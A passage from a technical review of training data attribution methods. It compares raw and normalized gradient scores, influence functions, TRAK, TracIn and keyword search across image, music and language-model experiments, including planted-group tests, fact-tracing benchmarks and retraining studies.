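Even a short d can have a large effect if the training gradients differ more along it than along other directions. In the larger InspireMusic model, d has a length of 0.28, compared with 1 if all the test gradients pointed the same way. Suppose, using invented values, that the cosines between the clips' gradients and the direction of d have a standard deviation of 0.3, and that their cosines with the direction of a typical r_t have a standard deviation of 0.1. The shared term then varies by 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.084 from clip to clip, and the piece's own term by about 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096. The shared term therefore accounts for 0.084² / (0.084²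 + 0.096²) = 43% of the variance.

The measured lengths of d fit this explanation. The length is about 0.2 in the two MusicGen models, where the global share for dot products is 11% to 13%, and about 0.29 in the InspireMusic models, where the share is 36% to 40%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two families differ in other ways. For example, InspireMusic processes the text prompt with the same network that generates the music, so a format common to all prompts could contribute to its shared direction. Han and colleagues did not test this.

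TRAK and LoGra have lower global shares because they multiply by an inverse curvature matrix, which shrinks directions common to many training gradients. Lowering TRAK's λ from 1 to 0.01, which strengthens this effect, reduced its global share further, to between 1.4% and 2.2%. A low share doesn't prove that the scores are good, since random scores have the lowest share. But averaging the scores of three models raised TRAK's share by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the rise should have been noticeably larger if the low share came mostly from random differences between trained models.

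TracIn has the highest global share in every model, perhaps partly because of its checkpoint weights. The learning rate fell during fine-tuning, so the first two of the four checkpoints have 82% of the total weight. If the pieces' gradients are more alike early in fine-tuning, before a model has learned the details of the music, TracIn would give extra weight to what they share.

### Does gradient norm matter after all?

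A clip's global score for dot products hardly depends on its gradient norm (see the previous section). The same holds for every other method except TracIn, with a rank correlation of at most 0.18 in absolute value. For TracIn, the correlation reached 0.32 in the InspireMusic models. A clip's cosine with the shared direction predicted its global score much better, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.90 for TracIn and 0.44 to 0.71 for LoGra.

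One possible reason is that every clip has the same number of audio tokens, 2,000 for MusicGen and 750 for InspireMusic. Averaging over that many tokens may also smooth out differences in how well a model predicts individual clips. If the norms all lay within a narrow range, they could not have had much effect on any score. This is a conjecture, and measuring the spread of the norms across the 30,000 clips would help settle it.

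A second reason is that the global share misses some kinds of dominance. In the two-parameter model from the first section, the outlier ranks first for nearly half of all test-gradient directions. But if the test gradients are spread evenly around the circle, every direction has an opposite, and reversing the test gradient flips the sign of every score. The outlier's average score is therefore zero, and so is the global share.

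The close match between dot-product and cosine results is also weaker evidence than it seems. Making one clip's gradient ten times as long multiplies both its global and its specific scores by ten. If long gradients are equally common in all directions, the global share therefore barely changes, even though clips with long gradients fill the top and bottom of every ranking.

The counts on MNIST and CIFAR10 are compatible with the variance shares in the music models because they measure different things. Barshan and colleagues counted which examples ranked first, and the influence function, which includes the inverse curvature matrix, did badly. Han and colleagues measured how similar whole score lists were, and the methods with an inverse curvature matrix did best. That matrix shrinks common directions and amplifies rare ones, so it could make the lists less similar overall and still put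 the same unusual examples at the top. Checking this would require counting repeated top clips in the music models, for both dot products and cosine.

### How far the scores agree with each other

The more gradient norms matter in practice, the more the rankings of training data from raw and normalized gradients should differ. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tests how far the two rankings agree for seven language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on five tasks, including mathematics, coding and question answering, and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. The twelve methods included raw gradients, unit-length gradients, gradients adjusted for the optimizer Adam and an influence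 function with an approximate inverse Hessian.

These four methods produced similar patterns of similarity between documents. Given one method's scores for two documents, a simple classifier could usually predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Its accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family (chance is 50%). But rank correlations over all the documents were only moderate within families, and the influence function's rankings had almost no correlation with those of the other gradient methods.

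Agreement of 75% between raw and unit-length gradients on the order of document pairs is less impressive than it sounds. For any test input, the dot product and the cosine have the same sign, so both methods rank a document with a positive score above one with a negative score. When half of the scores are positive, half of all random pairs are of this kind. Even if differences in norm completely scrambled the order of the other pairs, the methods would agree on half of those by chance, which gives 75% overall.

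One possible explanation for high pairwise accuracy despite almost no rank correlation is that the experimenters fitted a separate classifier for each test input, and it could learn a negative weight. A ranking that exactly reverses another therefore counts as perfectly predictable. If the influence function's order roughly matched the other methods' order for some test inputs and reversed it for others, the average correlation would be near zero and the pairwise accuracy would still be high. That accuracy would not help someone who wanted both methods to return the same documents.

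Dominance concerns the top of the list, where all the scores are positive, so methods can agree on sign and still rank different examples highest. Rank-biased overlap, one of the study's measures, compares two lists and gives the most weight to their top entries. On this measure, the two methods based on text embeddings stood out as a group, but the gradient methods did not. The choice of normalization therefore probably matters most at the top. However, the study was not designed to test for outliers, and a random sample of 1,000 documents will usually miss a kind of outlier that makes up one document in 10,000.

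### What a count cannot show

These counts don't measure whether the repeated examples deserve their rank. In the line-fitting illustration from the first section, an attribution method that returned the outlier for every test input would have the lowest possible count and would be correct. The clips with the highest global scores in the music models also had a real effect, because fine-tuning without them made all four models worse at predicting their earlier outputs than fine-tuning without random clips did.

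An example that keeps coming back may also matter even if it looks irrelevant. Choe and colleagues suggest, as a third explanation for the odd passages in their results, that gradients may reflect features of the text that people hardly notice. For example, a page of poorly formatted prose could have taught a model something about punctuation that it uses in every answer.

The painting is the opposite case. It had a long gradient at one checkpoint because of the timestep drawn for it. It also ranked near the top for unrelated images, but a different random draw could have put another painting in its place. In a table of repeated examples, it would look the same as the outlier in the line fit. Retraining without each of them would show the difference, because the line would move a long way but the image model would probably hardly change.

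## Tests in which the right training examples are known

To test whether a score ranks the right training examples first, researchers build cases in which they know those examples in advance. The result depends on what they count as right, which can be an example with the same label as the test input, a group of images planted to cause the prediction, a document that states a fact, or a document that makes the model more likely to repeat that fact.

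### The same class as the test input

In 2020, Hanawa and colleagues proposed three tests as minimal requirements for any score that explains a prediction by showing similar training examples.

- The model randomization test ranks the training examples twice, once with the trained model and once with a model whose parameters are random. If the two rankings are alike, the score ignores what the model learned.
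- The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicted for the test input. An explanation such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" would make no sense to a user.
- The identical subclass test merges the classes of a dataset at random into two new ones and trains a model on the merged labels. Cats and trucks might both become class A, for example. The top-ranked example must come from the same original class as the test input, so a score cannot pass just by matching labels.

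The tests used logistic regressions and neural networks on six datasets of images, text and tabular data. Nearly all the networks were small, with between 1,000 and 27,000 parameters. The table gives the average share of test inputs for which the top-ranked training example was right.

| Score | Randomization test | Right class | Right original class after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | passed | 70% | 40% |
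| Gradient cosine | passed | 99.6% | 75% |
| Influence function | passed | 37% | 31% |
| Influence function with the Fisher matrix | passed | 23% | 18% |
| ℓ-relative influence | passed | 78% | 66% |
| Cosine of the last hidden layer's activations | passed | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine of all hidden layers' activations | failed | 87% | 74% |

Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only gradient cosine did well on all three tests, and they recommend it for this kind of explanation.

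They also examined why the dot products failed. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR10, they plotted the norms of the vectors that each score multiplies. This vector is the gradient for the dot product and the gradient multiplied by H^(−1/2) for the influence function. Few training images had vectors with very large norms, but the dot product and both influence functions picked only those images, and they repeatedly picked the same few for test images of different classes.

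Dividing by the norm is a more direct check because it changes nothing else about the score. On this network, it raised the Fisher version's success rate on the class test from 20% to 93%.

The same division barely helped the influence function that uses the Hessian, which rose from 10% to 12%, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes. The divided version is ℓ-relative influence, which averaged 78% despite this failure. Similarly, in a logistic regression on CIFAR10, the Hessian version scored 13% and the Fisher version 99%. In logistic regression the two matrices are equal if the Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictions, so the gap must come from how the experimenters estimated or inverted them. Removing the norm does not fix a score whose curvature matrix is inaccurate. These results also cast some doubt on the high counts of different examples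 that Barshan and colleagues reported for RelatIF on CIFAR10, since a score that picks almost at random would also produce high counts.

The dot product does not always fail the class test. With logistic regression on CIFAR10, it passed for every test input. That model was only 35% accurate, so it probably predicted most of its training images badly, leaving few residuals close to zero.

Sharing the test image's class is a doubtful standard for judging which training examples an attribution method should find. Suppose a classifier learns that blue backgrounds go with boats and brown ones with cars. A training photograph of a car on a brown road strengthens the same rule as one of a boat on blue water, so it can help the model recognize another boat. If an attribution score ranked that car first for a boat image, a test that accepts only examples of the same class would count this as an error.

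The class test is also easy to pass for the wrong reasons. A method that returned a random training image from the predicted class would score 100%. It would also pass the randomization test, because a random ranking is uncorrelated with any other ranking. Gradient cosine has an advantage on the class test because its formula favours training examples with the test input's label, as the section on dividing by the norm explained.

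Hanawa and colleagues defend the class tests on different grounds. They cite a finding by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make errors. A user who is shown a dog as the reason for a prediction of "cat" may stop trusting an accurate model. This argument concerns how convincing an explanation is to its reader, while only the randomization test concerns whether the explanation reflects the model.

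The subclass test is harder to pass by accident, and gradient cosine did worse on it. It scored 97% for a convolutional network on MNIST, but on CIFAR10 it scored 43% for a convolutional network and 54% for MobileNetV2, a larger image classifier with 2.2 million parameters. Picking at random from the correct merged class would give about 20%. Comparing the activations of all hidden layers did better on both CIFAR10 networks, with 50% and 71%. When all of the top ten examples had to come from the right original class, gradient cosine succeeded for only 1% and 6% of the test images.

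This shortfall may be partly due to the models, because training a network to tell A from B does not require it to separate cats from trucks within the same class. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the networks' activations and found clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR10.

### A planted group that the model learns too well

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd ran a test that identifies the right training examples by cause and effect. They added 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST, labelled "airplane", to the 10,000 CIFAR10 training photographs of frogs and airplanes. A network trained on the photographs alone is close to chance on MNIST digits, with an error rate of 47.5%. A network trained with the zeros included labelled every zero in the test set "airplane", so the 150 images as a group caused those predictions.

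They trained 30 copies of ResNet9 from different random starting points. For each copy, they picked a random test image of a zero, scored all the training images, and used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how highly the planted zeros ranked. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of images so far that are planted, and recall is the share of planted images that have already appeared. The area is 1 if all 150 planted zeros come first. A random ranking would give about 0.015, because the planted zeros make up 1.5% of the training set.

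None of the original methods consistently placed the zeros in the top five, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest, although the network had predicted "airplane". Replacing gradients with unit vectors increased the area for every method, by a factor of up to 25. Since the area cannot exceed 1, the method that gained most must have started at 0.04 or less, not far above chance. The top five images under every renormalized score were consistently zeros, and GAS, the renormalized version of TracIn, did best by a wide margin.

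The planted zeros scored badly because the network predicted them too well. Their median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs, and the ratio of the two groups' gradient norms followed the losses closely. Zeros are simple and look nothing like photographs, so one easily learned feature separates them from everything else. Each of the 150 zeros pushes the network towards that feature and lowers the loss on the other 149.

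Suppose a planted zero has a loss of 0.0001 and an airplane photograph has a loss of 0.1. The network then gives their labels probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.905, so the photograph's residual is about 950 times as long. If the activations are equally long, the photograph outranks even a perfectly aligned zero when the cosine between the photograph's gradient and the test gradient is above about 0.001. Among 10,000 photographs, many will have a cosine that high.

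The outliers in this test are ordinary photographs, while the zeros that caused the prediction have small gradients. Looking only at the examples with the largest gradients would miss all of the planted zeros.

A low influence score is still correct for deleting a single zero, because the model can learn the same thing from the other 149. The test therefore shows that scores built for single deletions are bad at finding groups.

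The test is also easy by design, as Hammoudeh and Lowd say. The planted zeros are the only digits in the training set, so comparing raw pixels should find them too. That the original methods fail is therefore stronger evidence than that the renormalized ones succeed.

### Documents that state a fact

When a language model repeats information, the training documents that contain it are the natural candidates for the right examples. In 2024, Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar this way on an 8-billion-parameter language model. They wrote prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:" for 5,415 facts from T-REx, a dataset of facts extracted automatically from Wikipedia. The model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong.

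They searched two collections. One contained 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact. The other was C4, the web corpus the model was trained on, which has 365 million documents and 160 billion tokens. Nobody has marked which C4 documents state which facts, so they used a separate language model trained to judge whether a passage supports a statement. A manual check found that it was wrong for 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

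They measured how often a text that states the fact appeared among the ten highest-ranked, and they also computed a tail-patch score. For each of the top ten texts, they trained the finished model for one more step on that text alone and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The score is the average of these increases. For comparison, they also ran BM25 keyword search and Gecko, a neural model that represents texts as vectors so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.

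| Method | Wikipedia: fact in top ten | Wikipedia: tail-patch | C4: fact in top ten | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41% | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31% | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Dot product | 11.4% | +0.35% | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 35.8% | +0.65% | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% | 51.5% | +2.11% |

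Within each collection, the dot product and cosine rows differ only in whether the gradients are scaled to unit length. For C4, both rows also include TrackStar's correction for outlier parameters.

Scaling gradients to unit length tripled the success rate on Wikipedia sentences and raised it 26-fold on C4. Chang and colleagues report that without this scaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant documents with large gradients. Summing the loss over tokens favours such documents, so these outliers rank highly because of their length and need not be mislabelled or especially hard to predict. The Wikipedia candidates were single sentences, while C4 documents had up to 2,048 tokens, which may explain why the dot product did so much worse on C4.

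A large search also exposes outliers that a small one can miss. TRAK had done well in earlier work, where each fact had only 300 wrong candidates. Chang and colleagues reproduced that result, with a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence) of 0.401, but the score fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences. If one sentence in 10,000 had a gradient large enough to outrank the right one, a set of 300 candidates would usually contain none, but the full collection would contain about 2,000. They attribute most of the failure to TRAK's lack of unit normalization and its use of log-odds gradients with a correction for each whole text instead of each token.

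The other two parts of TrackStar mattered less. On the Wikipedia sentences, adding either the correction for outlier parameters or a standard curvature matrix to gradient cosine raised the success rate from 35.8% to about 40%, and using both did not raise it further. Building the curvature matrix partly from the queries' gradients, which suppresses what the queries share, raised the rate to 49.6%.

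### Stating a fact and changing the prediction

The sentences known to state a fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. Yet about half of TrackStar's top-ten lists contained no sentence stating the fact. On C4, TrackStar's documents had more than 2.5 times as much effect as BM25's, but BM25 found a document stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar.

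The documents that Chang and colleagues found suggest how a text can influence a model's answer without stating the fact. The top result for the prompt about the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The top result for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was a page about a professor with the same first name. Such a page might teach a model to associate Ethiopian names with Ethiopian places, which would help it guess "Addis Ababa". Of the top documents, 62% mentioned at least part of the answer. But some results seem to be plain errors, such as the podcast page about comics that was the top document for the city where Cadillac was formed.

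The tail-patch score also bears on whether an attribution score should include the gradient norm. On C4, documents chosen by the dot product raised the probability by 0.04%, while those chosen by gradient cosine raised it by 1.95%. The dot product estimates nearly what the tail-patch score measures, the effect of one training step on one document, and a longer gradient should produce a larger step. Normalization discards this information about step size, so it would lower the tail-patch score if the dot product were accurate. Chang and colleagues find the result surprising on theoretical grounds and conclude that normalization removes noise.

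The optimizer may be another reason. Adafactor rescales each parameter's gradient and, in its standard form, limits the size of any single update, so a document with a gradient a hundred times as long as usual would not move the model a hundred times as far. If that happened here, the gradient norm overstated the effect of the real training step, and dividing by it corrected the overstatement. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

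The tail-patch score has two weaknesses as ground truth. It favours gradient methods over keyword search, because the tail-patch step starts from the same finished model on which TrackStar computes its gradients. It also measures the effect of seeing a document once more. If the model has already learned a fact from thousands of pages, another page that states it will change little, even though the model learned the fact from such pages. This may partly explain why sentences that state the fact score low. Chang and colleagues mention the same kind of saturation as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting documents for the most common facts.

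### Facts that exist nowhere else

It can be unclear where a model learned a real fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* removes this doubt in its benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of invented fact.

One kind of test uses functions, each of which has a name the model has never seen and returns the same new token for every input. The documents about a function are short texts in seven styles, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. The test question uses a phrase ("The output of ... is") and a number that appear in none of these documents. The other kind uses a rule that sends an object to a queue named Cedar or Birch depending on one of four properties. Without fine-tuning, the model answers these questions at chance level.

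The number of documents per fact, N, varied from 1 to 50. The measure was recall, the share of a fact's N documents that ranked in the top N. In one version of the function test, the training set also contained an equal number of one-line distractors that copied the wording of the test question but were about another function.

Gradient cosine and the dot product had low recall on both tests. Their recall stayed below 0.35 at every N on the function test, and no gradient method exceeded 0.32 on the sorting rules. Only TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function with an efficient approximation of the curvature matrix, did well on the function test, and both got worse as the number of documents grew. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per function to below 0.1 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero at every N.

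Gradient cosine had passed the class test almost perfectly. It probably failed here because dividing by the norm of a whole document cannot restore the tokens that the model has already learned, as the section on changing the loss explained. Log-odds gradients and top-token scoring deal with this. The experimenters tested them with the dot product for 50 functions, 50 documents per function and distractors:

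| Loss for the training gradients | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Random ranking would give a recall of 0.01. Either change alone recovered about a third of the documents, and the two together recovered all of them. For one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy gave the highest scores to the names of the objects and ranked the document 1,499th of 1,500. Log-odds gave the highest scores to the words Cedar and Birch, and the document rose to 12th. The benchmark has no top-token result for gradient cosine, which does not split into token scores.

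These results probably overstate how much log-odds gradients would help in pretraining. When trained on 50 facts, the models took about 1,000 steps, or about 2,000 with distractors, and saw each document between 4 and 200 times. They had probably learned to predict many of the tokens with high confidence, which strengthens the low-loss penalty. The training also damaged the models. The base model scored 49.5% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while three of the fine-tuned models scored between 19.7% and 33.9%.

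In Chang and colleagues' test of a pretrained model, TRAK's factor Q, which is 1 minus the average token probability, lay between 0.6 and 1.0 for the candidate texts. The model therefore gave the tokens of every text an average probability of 0.4 or less. Because Q varied by less than a factor of two, it could hardly reorder millions of candidates, and Chang and colleagues found that it had little effect on their results. They also compared several losses and found that ordinary cross-entropy gradients worked best for TrackStar.

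The two findings only partly conflict. The benchmark applies log-odds to each token separately, whereas TRAK's original version treats a text as a whole. A pretraining document can contain a few tokens that the model predicts with near certainty even if the average probability of its tokens is low. Nobody has shown that token-level log-odds helps when searching a full pretraining corpus.

The benchmark's distractors raise the same question as the Amsterdam orchestra. Each one ends with the answer token of a real function, so it teaches the model both the form of the test question and a token that can answer it. It might therefore influence the prediction, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. The accuracy figures give some support for doing so. Without distractors, the models answered every question correctly with five or more documents per function. With distractors, accuracy ranged from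 78% to 99%. As a group, the distractors did not help the models answer, so a score that ranks many of them as the most helpful documents is probably wrong. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence about the single distractor that ends with the right token.

### Where keyword search still wins

BM25 scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It uses neither the model nor its gradients. In C4, it found supporting documents for far more of the facts than TrackStar did. On the invented facts, it performed strongly in every setting, including the one with distractors, and the standard gradient methods mostly failed.

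The questions suit BM25 because they contain rare names. Almost every page that could answer a prompt about Carleton College contains the college's name, and each invented function has a name that occurs only in its own documents. The distractors share the question's common words but not the function's name, so they do not mislead BM25 much. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* treats BM25's success as a sign that the gradient methods fail to extract links that are plainly there in the text. It also treats this success as a limitation, because future tests should not have such an easy shortcut.

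Keyword search does worse when the wording is less of a clue to the right training examples. In Wu and colleagues' test with swapped place names, it did clearly worse than DDA. Scores from BM25, a keyword search method, also can't show which of two pages with the same words had more effect on the model.

In the invented-function test, computing EK-FAC, dot-product and cosine scores for 5,000 documents took about 39 hours on a data-centre GPU, while BM25, a keyword search method, takes about six seconds on an ordinary processor. An engineer who wants to know where a model could have read a fact would do better to start with keyword search, and use gradients to find which documents changed the model.

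## Retraining without the top-ranked examples

Unlike tests with known answers, retraining doesn't require anyone to decide which training examples count as right. An experimenter removes the examples that a score ranks highest for a test input, retrains the model and measures how much the prediction changes. If dividing by the gradient norm discards real influence, removing the examples ranked highest by normalized scores should change the prediction less than removing those ranked highest by raw scores.

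### Removing a single example

In 2020, Barshan and colleagues ran this test on a logistic regression that classifies MNIST digits. They trained it to convergence and fixed every source of randomness, so only the missing image could make a retrained model differ from the original. For each of 100 random test images, they removed the training image with the highest positive score and retrained. As a baseline, they instead removed the test image's nearest neighbour in the training set and retrained. The table gives averages, with the standard error for the test loss.

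| Method that chose the removed image | Rise in test loss | Distance the parameters moved | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| θ-relative influence | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes in loss over the whole training set.

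Removing the influence function's top-ranked examples raised the test loss most, but its lead of about 0.002 over RelatIF is no larger than the standard errors. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether RelatIF gives up any influence on the test image. The standard error of the per-image differences would be a better test, because all the methods were evaluated on the same 100 test images, but the published table does not include it. With 100 images, a standard error of 0.0023 implies a standard deviation of 0.023, more than twice the average effect, so a few test images probably account for much of the total.

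The side effects differ far more clearly. Dividing the last column by √60,000 (there are 60,000 training images) gives a typical change per image of 0.0036 for the influence function and about 0.0003 for RelatIF. Removing the influence function's choice affected the test image about 3 times as much as it affected a typical training image. For RelatIF's choice, the ratio was 26 to 31. Compared with the influence function's choice, RelatIF's had about 80% of the effect on the test image and about a tenth of the effect on a typical training image.

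The influence function should do well here, because a logistic regression trained to convergence meets its assumptions. Even in a linear model, however, it understates the effect of examples with high leverage. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, describe four second-hand chairs, three of them large and one small, and a straight line that predicts height from weight. The line predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Refitting it without each chair in turn gives these changes in that prediction:

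| Removed chair | Residual (cm) | Change according to the influence function (cm) | Actual change (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kg, 60 cm | 0.41 | +0.07 | +4.77 |
| 8.5 kg, 85 cm | −2.59 | +0.88 | +1.24 |
| 9 kg, 90 cm | −0.14 | +0.05 | +0.08 |
| 9.5 kg, 95 cm | 2.32 | −1.00 | −1.66 |

The small chair is an outlier, and deleting it has the largest effect of the four examples. Because its leverage is 0.986, the influence function understates that effect by a factor of 73 and ranks the chair third. Normalizing makes the ranking worse, since ℓ-relative influence and gradient cosine both put the chair last. Dividing the raw score by 1 minus the leverage corrects this by moving the chair up.

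### Why single removals tell little about neural networks

Unlike refitting a line, retraining a neural network gives a different result each time, and K and Søgaard measured how much this matters. They trained small convolutional networks to separate handwritten 0s from 1s (1,000 training images) and the letter A from B (about 800). For each of 200 test images, they computed the leave-one-out effect of every training image, along with several gradient-based scores. They repeated this with a different random initialization and compared the results. The overlap in the table is the share of the highest-scoring tenth of the training images that two models have in common, which would be about 10% by chance.

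| Score | Correlation, digits | Overlap, digits | Correlation, letters | Overlap, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.04 | 19% | 0.01 | 12% |
| Influence function | 0.02 | 26% | 0.00 | 27% |
| Dot product | 0.78 | 59% | 0.62 | 63% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.96 | 55% | 0.96 | 35% |

Removing the same training image had almost unrelated effects on two networks that differed only in their initial parameters. Changing the order of the training data or the batch size gave similar results. This is probably because the networks were 95% to 100% accurate on an easy task, so removing one image out of a thousand hardly affected any of them. The measured effect was then mostly random variation between training runs. Starting the runs with and without the image from the same parameters doesn't remove this noise, because deleting an image can change how the others are grouped into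 batches.

Stability doesn't show that a score is correct, and much of gradient cosine's correlation of 0.96 may come from the labels, which stay the same from one network to the next. With two classes, the sign of the cosine depends largely on whether the two images have the same label. At the top of the ranking, where users look, gradient cosine was less stable than the dot product, especially for the letters.

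Averaging over many runs makes the effect of removing a single example measurable, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as that effect shrinks relative to the variation between runs. Suppose the test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, and removing one example changes its average by δ. Averaging m runs with the example and m runs without it gives a difference with a standard error of σ√(2/m). For δ to be at least twice the standard error, m must be at least 8(σ/δ)². If σ is ten times δ, testing a single example takes at least 800 runs with it and 800 without it.

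Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced computation by reusing the same models for every example. They trained many image classifiers on random subsets of the training data, then estimated each example's effect by comparing the classifiers trained with it to those trained without it. If 2,000 models each train on a random half of the data, about 1,000 have seen any given example, and the estimated change in the chance of a correct prediction has a standard error of at most about 0.022.

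They called a training example memorized if models usually get it right after training on it and usually get it wrong when it is left out. Some memorized images mattered for particular test images. A class such as "bird" contains common and rare kinds, and a single training photograph of a rare kind can decide whether the model recognizes a similar test photograph. Discarding every atypical, hard-to-predict example as noise would remove these useful images.

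Unlike a globally influential example, a rare example of this sort helps only the few test images that resemble it. Its gradient points in the same direction as those images' gradients, so normalizing should not hide it. Scores from the final model may hide it, because a memorized example has a low loss by the end of training and is therefore subject to the low-loss penalty.

### Why the raw list should win if the formula is right

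Removing many examples at once produces a change large enough to stand out from the noise. It also makes it possible to check the first-order formula itself. According to that formula, deleting a set S of training examples raises the test loss by

(1/n) × Σ influence(i, test), summed over the examples i in S

If the first-order formula were exact, removing a set of examples would change the prediction by the sum of their raw scores. Removing the k examples with the highest raw scores would then change it the most, and a correction that reordered the examples could at best tie. The same holds for dot-product scores if they accurately estimate each example's contribution. So if removing the top k examples by normalized score changes the prediction more than removing the top k by raw score, the first-order formula is inaccurate for that model and that number of removals, but this does not show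 that the gradient norm is meaningless.

The formula can fail because the estimate for each example is wrong, either because the curvature matrix is only approximate or because the model did not reach a minimum. It can also fail because the parameters change too much for a first-order estimate. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. They continued training a finished model with and without one example, and averaged the difference in its predictions over the randomness of training. They show that the dot product is a first-order approximation of this difference. In their experiments on tables, images and text, first-order scores sometimes matched the difference well after a little further training but became less accurate as training went on. Influence functions were more stable, but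 never as accurate as first-order scores at their best. Retraining from scratch without 10% of the data changes the model far more than a short continuation does.

The formula also fails if examples can replace one another, as near-identical photographs can. K and Søgaard illustrate a classification problem in which deleting either of two neighbouring points hardly moves the decision boundary, but deleting both changes it completely.

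Such redundancy reverses a ranking in a small regression. The training set has 100 identical examples that depend only on the first parameter, and 10 examples that each depend on a different one of the other ten parameters. Every target is 1, and the training objective adds a penalty equal to the squared length of the parameter vector. The test input has a value of 1 for the first parameter and 0.05 for each of the other ten.

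Training sets the first parameter to 100/101 = 0.990, which leaves each copy with a residual of only 0.0099. Without the other 99, a copy would have a residual of 0.5, the same as each lone example. The copies' raw scores are small because their residuals are small. The influence function estimates that deleting one copy lowers the prediction by 0.0001 and deleting one lone example lowers it by 0.0125. The dot product also ranks the lone examples first, but gradient cosine ranks the copies first, scoring them 0.99 and the lone examples 0.05.

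| Examples removed | Drop in the prediction, raw ranking | Drop in the prediction, gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.256 | 0.010 |
| 98 | 0.317 | 0.323 |
| 100 | 0.331 | 0.990 |

The raw ranking does better until the list is long enough to include nearly the whole group. Two remaining copies keep the first parameter at 0.67, so removing most of the group has little effect. Removing all 100 copies lowers the prediction by 0.990, a hundred times the formula's estimate of 0.0098. In this model, someone who checked only short lists would conclude that normalizing throws away real influence, the opposite of what they would conclude from a list of 100.

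### Groups of photographs

In 2022, Hammoudeh and Lowd compared raw and renormalized rankings on ordinary photographs, without planted images. They trained ResNet9 on eight of the ten CIFAR10 classes, then fine-tuned it to tell the remaining two apart. They chose test photographs that such networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time, so that removing even a small part of the training set could make a visible difference. For each test photograph, they removed a percentage of the training photographs from the top of the ranking, trained 20 networks on the rest and counted how many misclassified it. They repeated this 30 times for each of five pairs of classes.

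Renormalized scores did as well as or better than raw scores at every percentage removed, for both influence functions and TracIn. Removing the top-ranked photographs by either kind of score raised the error rate much more than removing photographs at random. The representer point method did worse than random removal, so Hammoudeh and Lowd left it out of the comparison.

With 5% or less of the photographs removed, renormalized influence functions and GAS, the renormalized version of TracIn, did about equally well. At 10% and above, renormalized influence functions stopped improving while GAS continued to improve. Renormalized influence functions also lost some of their lead over raw ones as more photographs were removed, whereas GAS kept its lead over TracIn.

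By the argument about sums, the raw formulas fail here. Redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the regression above, normalizing is worse for short lists and better only for long ones. In this experiment it was never worse, and for influence functions its advantage shrank as the lists grew. Errors in the individual scores probably contribute, since neither the inverse curvature matrix nor the single-step estimate is reliable for a deep network.

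Class imbalance may confound this experiment. Gradient cosine gives higher scores to training examples with the test image's label. If a list contained photographs from only one class, removing 10% of the training set would leave 4,000 photographs of that class and 5,000 of the other. A network trained on that mixture would lean towards the larger class and misclassify more borderline images, whichever 1,000 photographs were missing. Random removal leaves the classes balanced, so it does not control for this. Removing random photographs from the test image's own class would have been a better baseline. Raw scores also favour the matching label to some extent, so the confound affects the comparison with random removal more than the comparison between raw and renormalized scores.

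### Documents that a language model needs

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests attribution methods by retraining a language model without the training documents that each method ranks highest. It retrains the model with eight random seeds and measures how far accuracy falls on questions about facts in FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark built from encyclopedia abstracts. The table shows the drop for the largest number of removed documents. The middle column is for each method as earlier work used it, and the last is for the version with the highest reported drop.

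| Method | Drop in accuracy, original version | Drop in accuracy, corrected version | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% | Log-odds loss |
| Dot product | 7% | 23% | Log-odds loss and top 10 tokens |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% | Log-odds loss and top 10 tokens |

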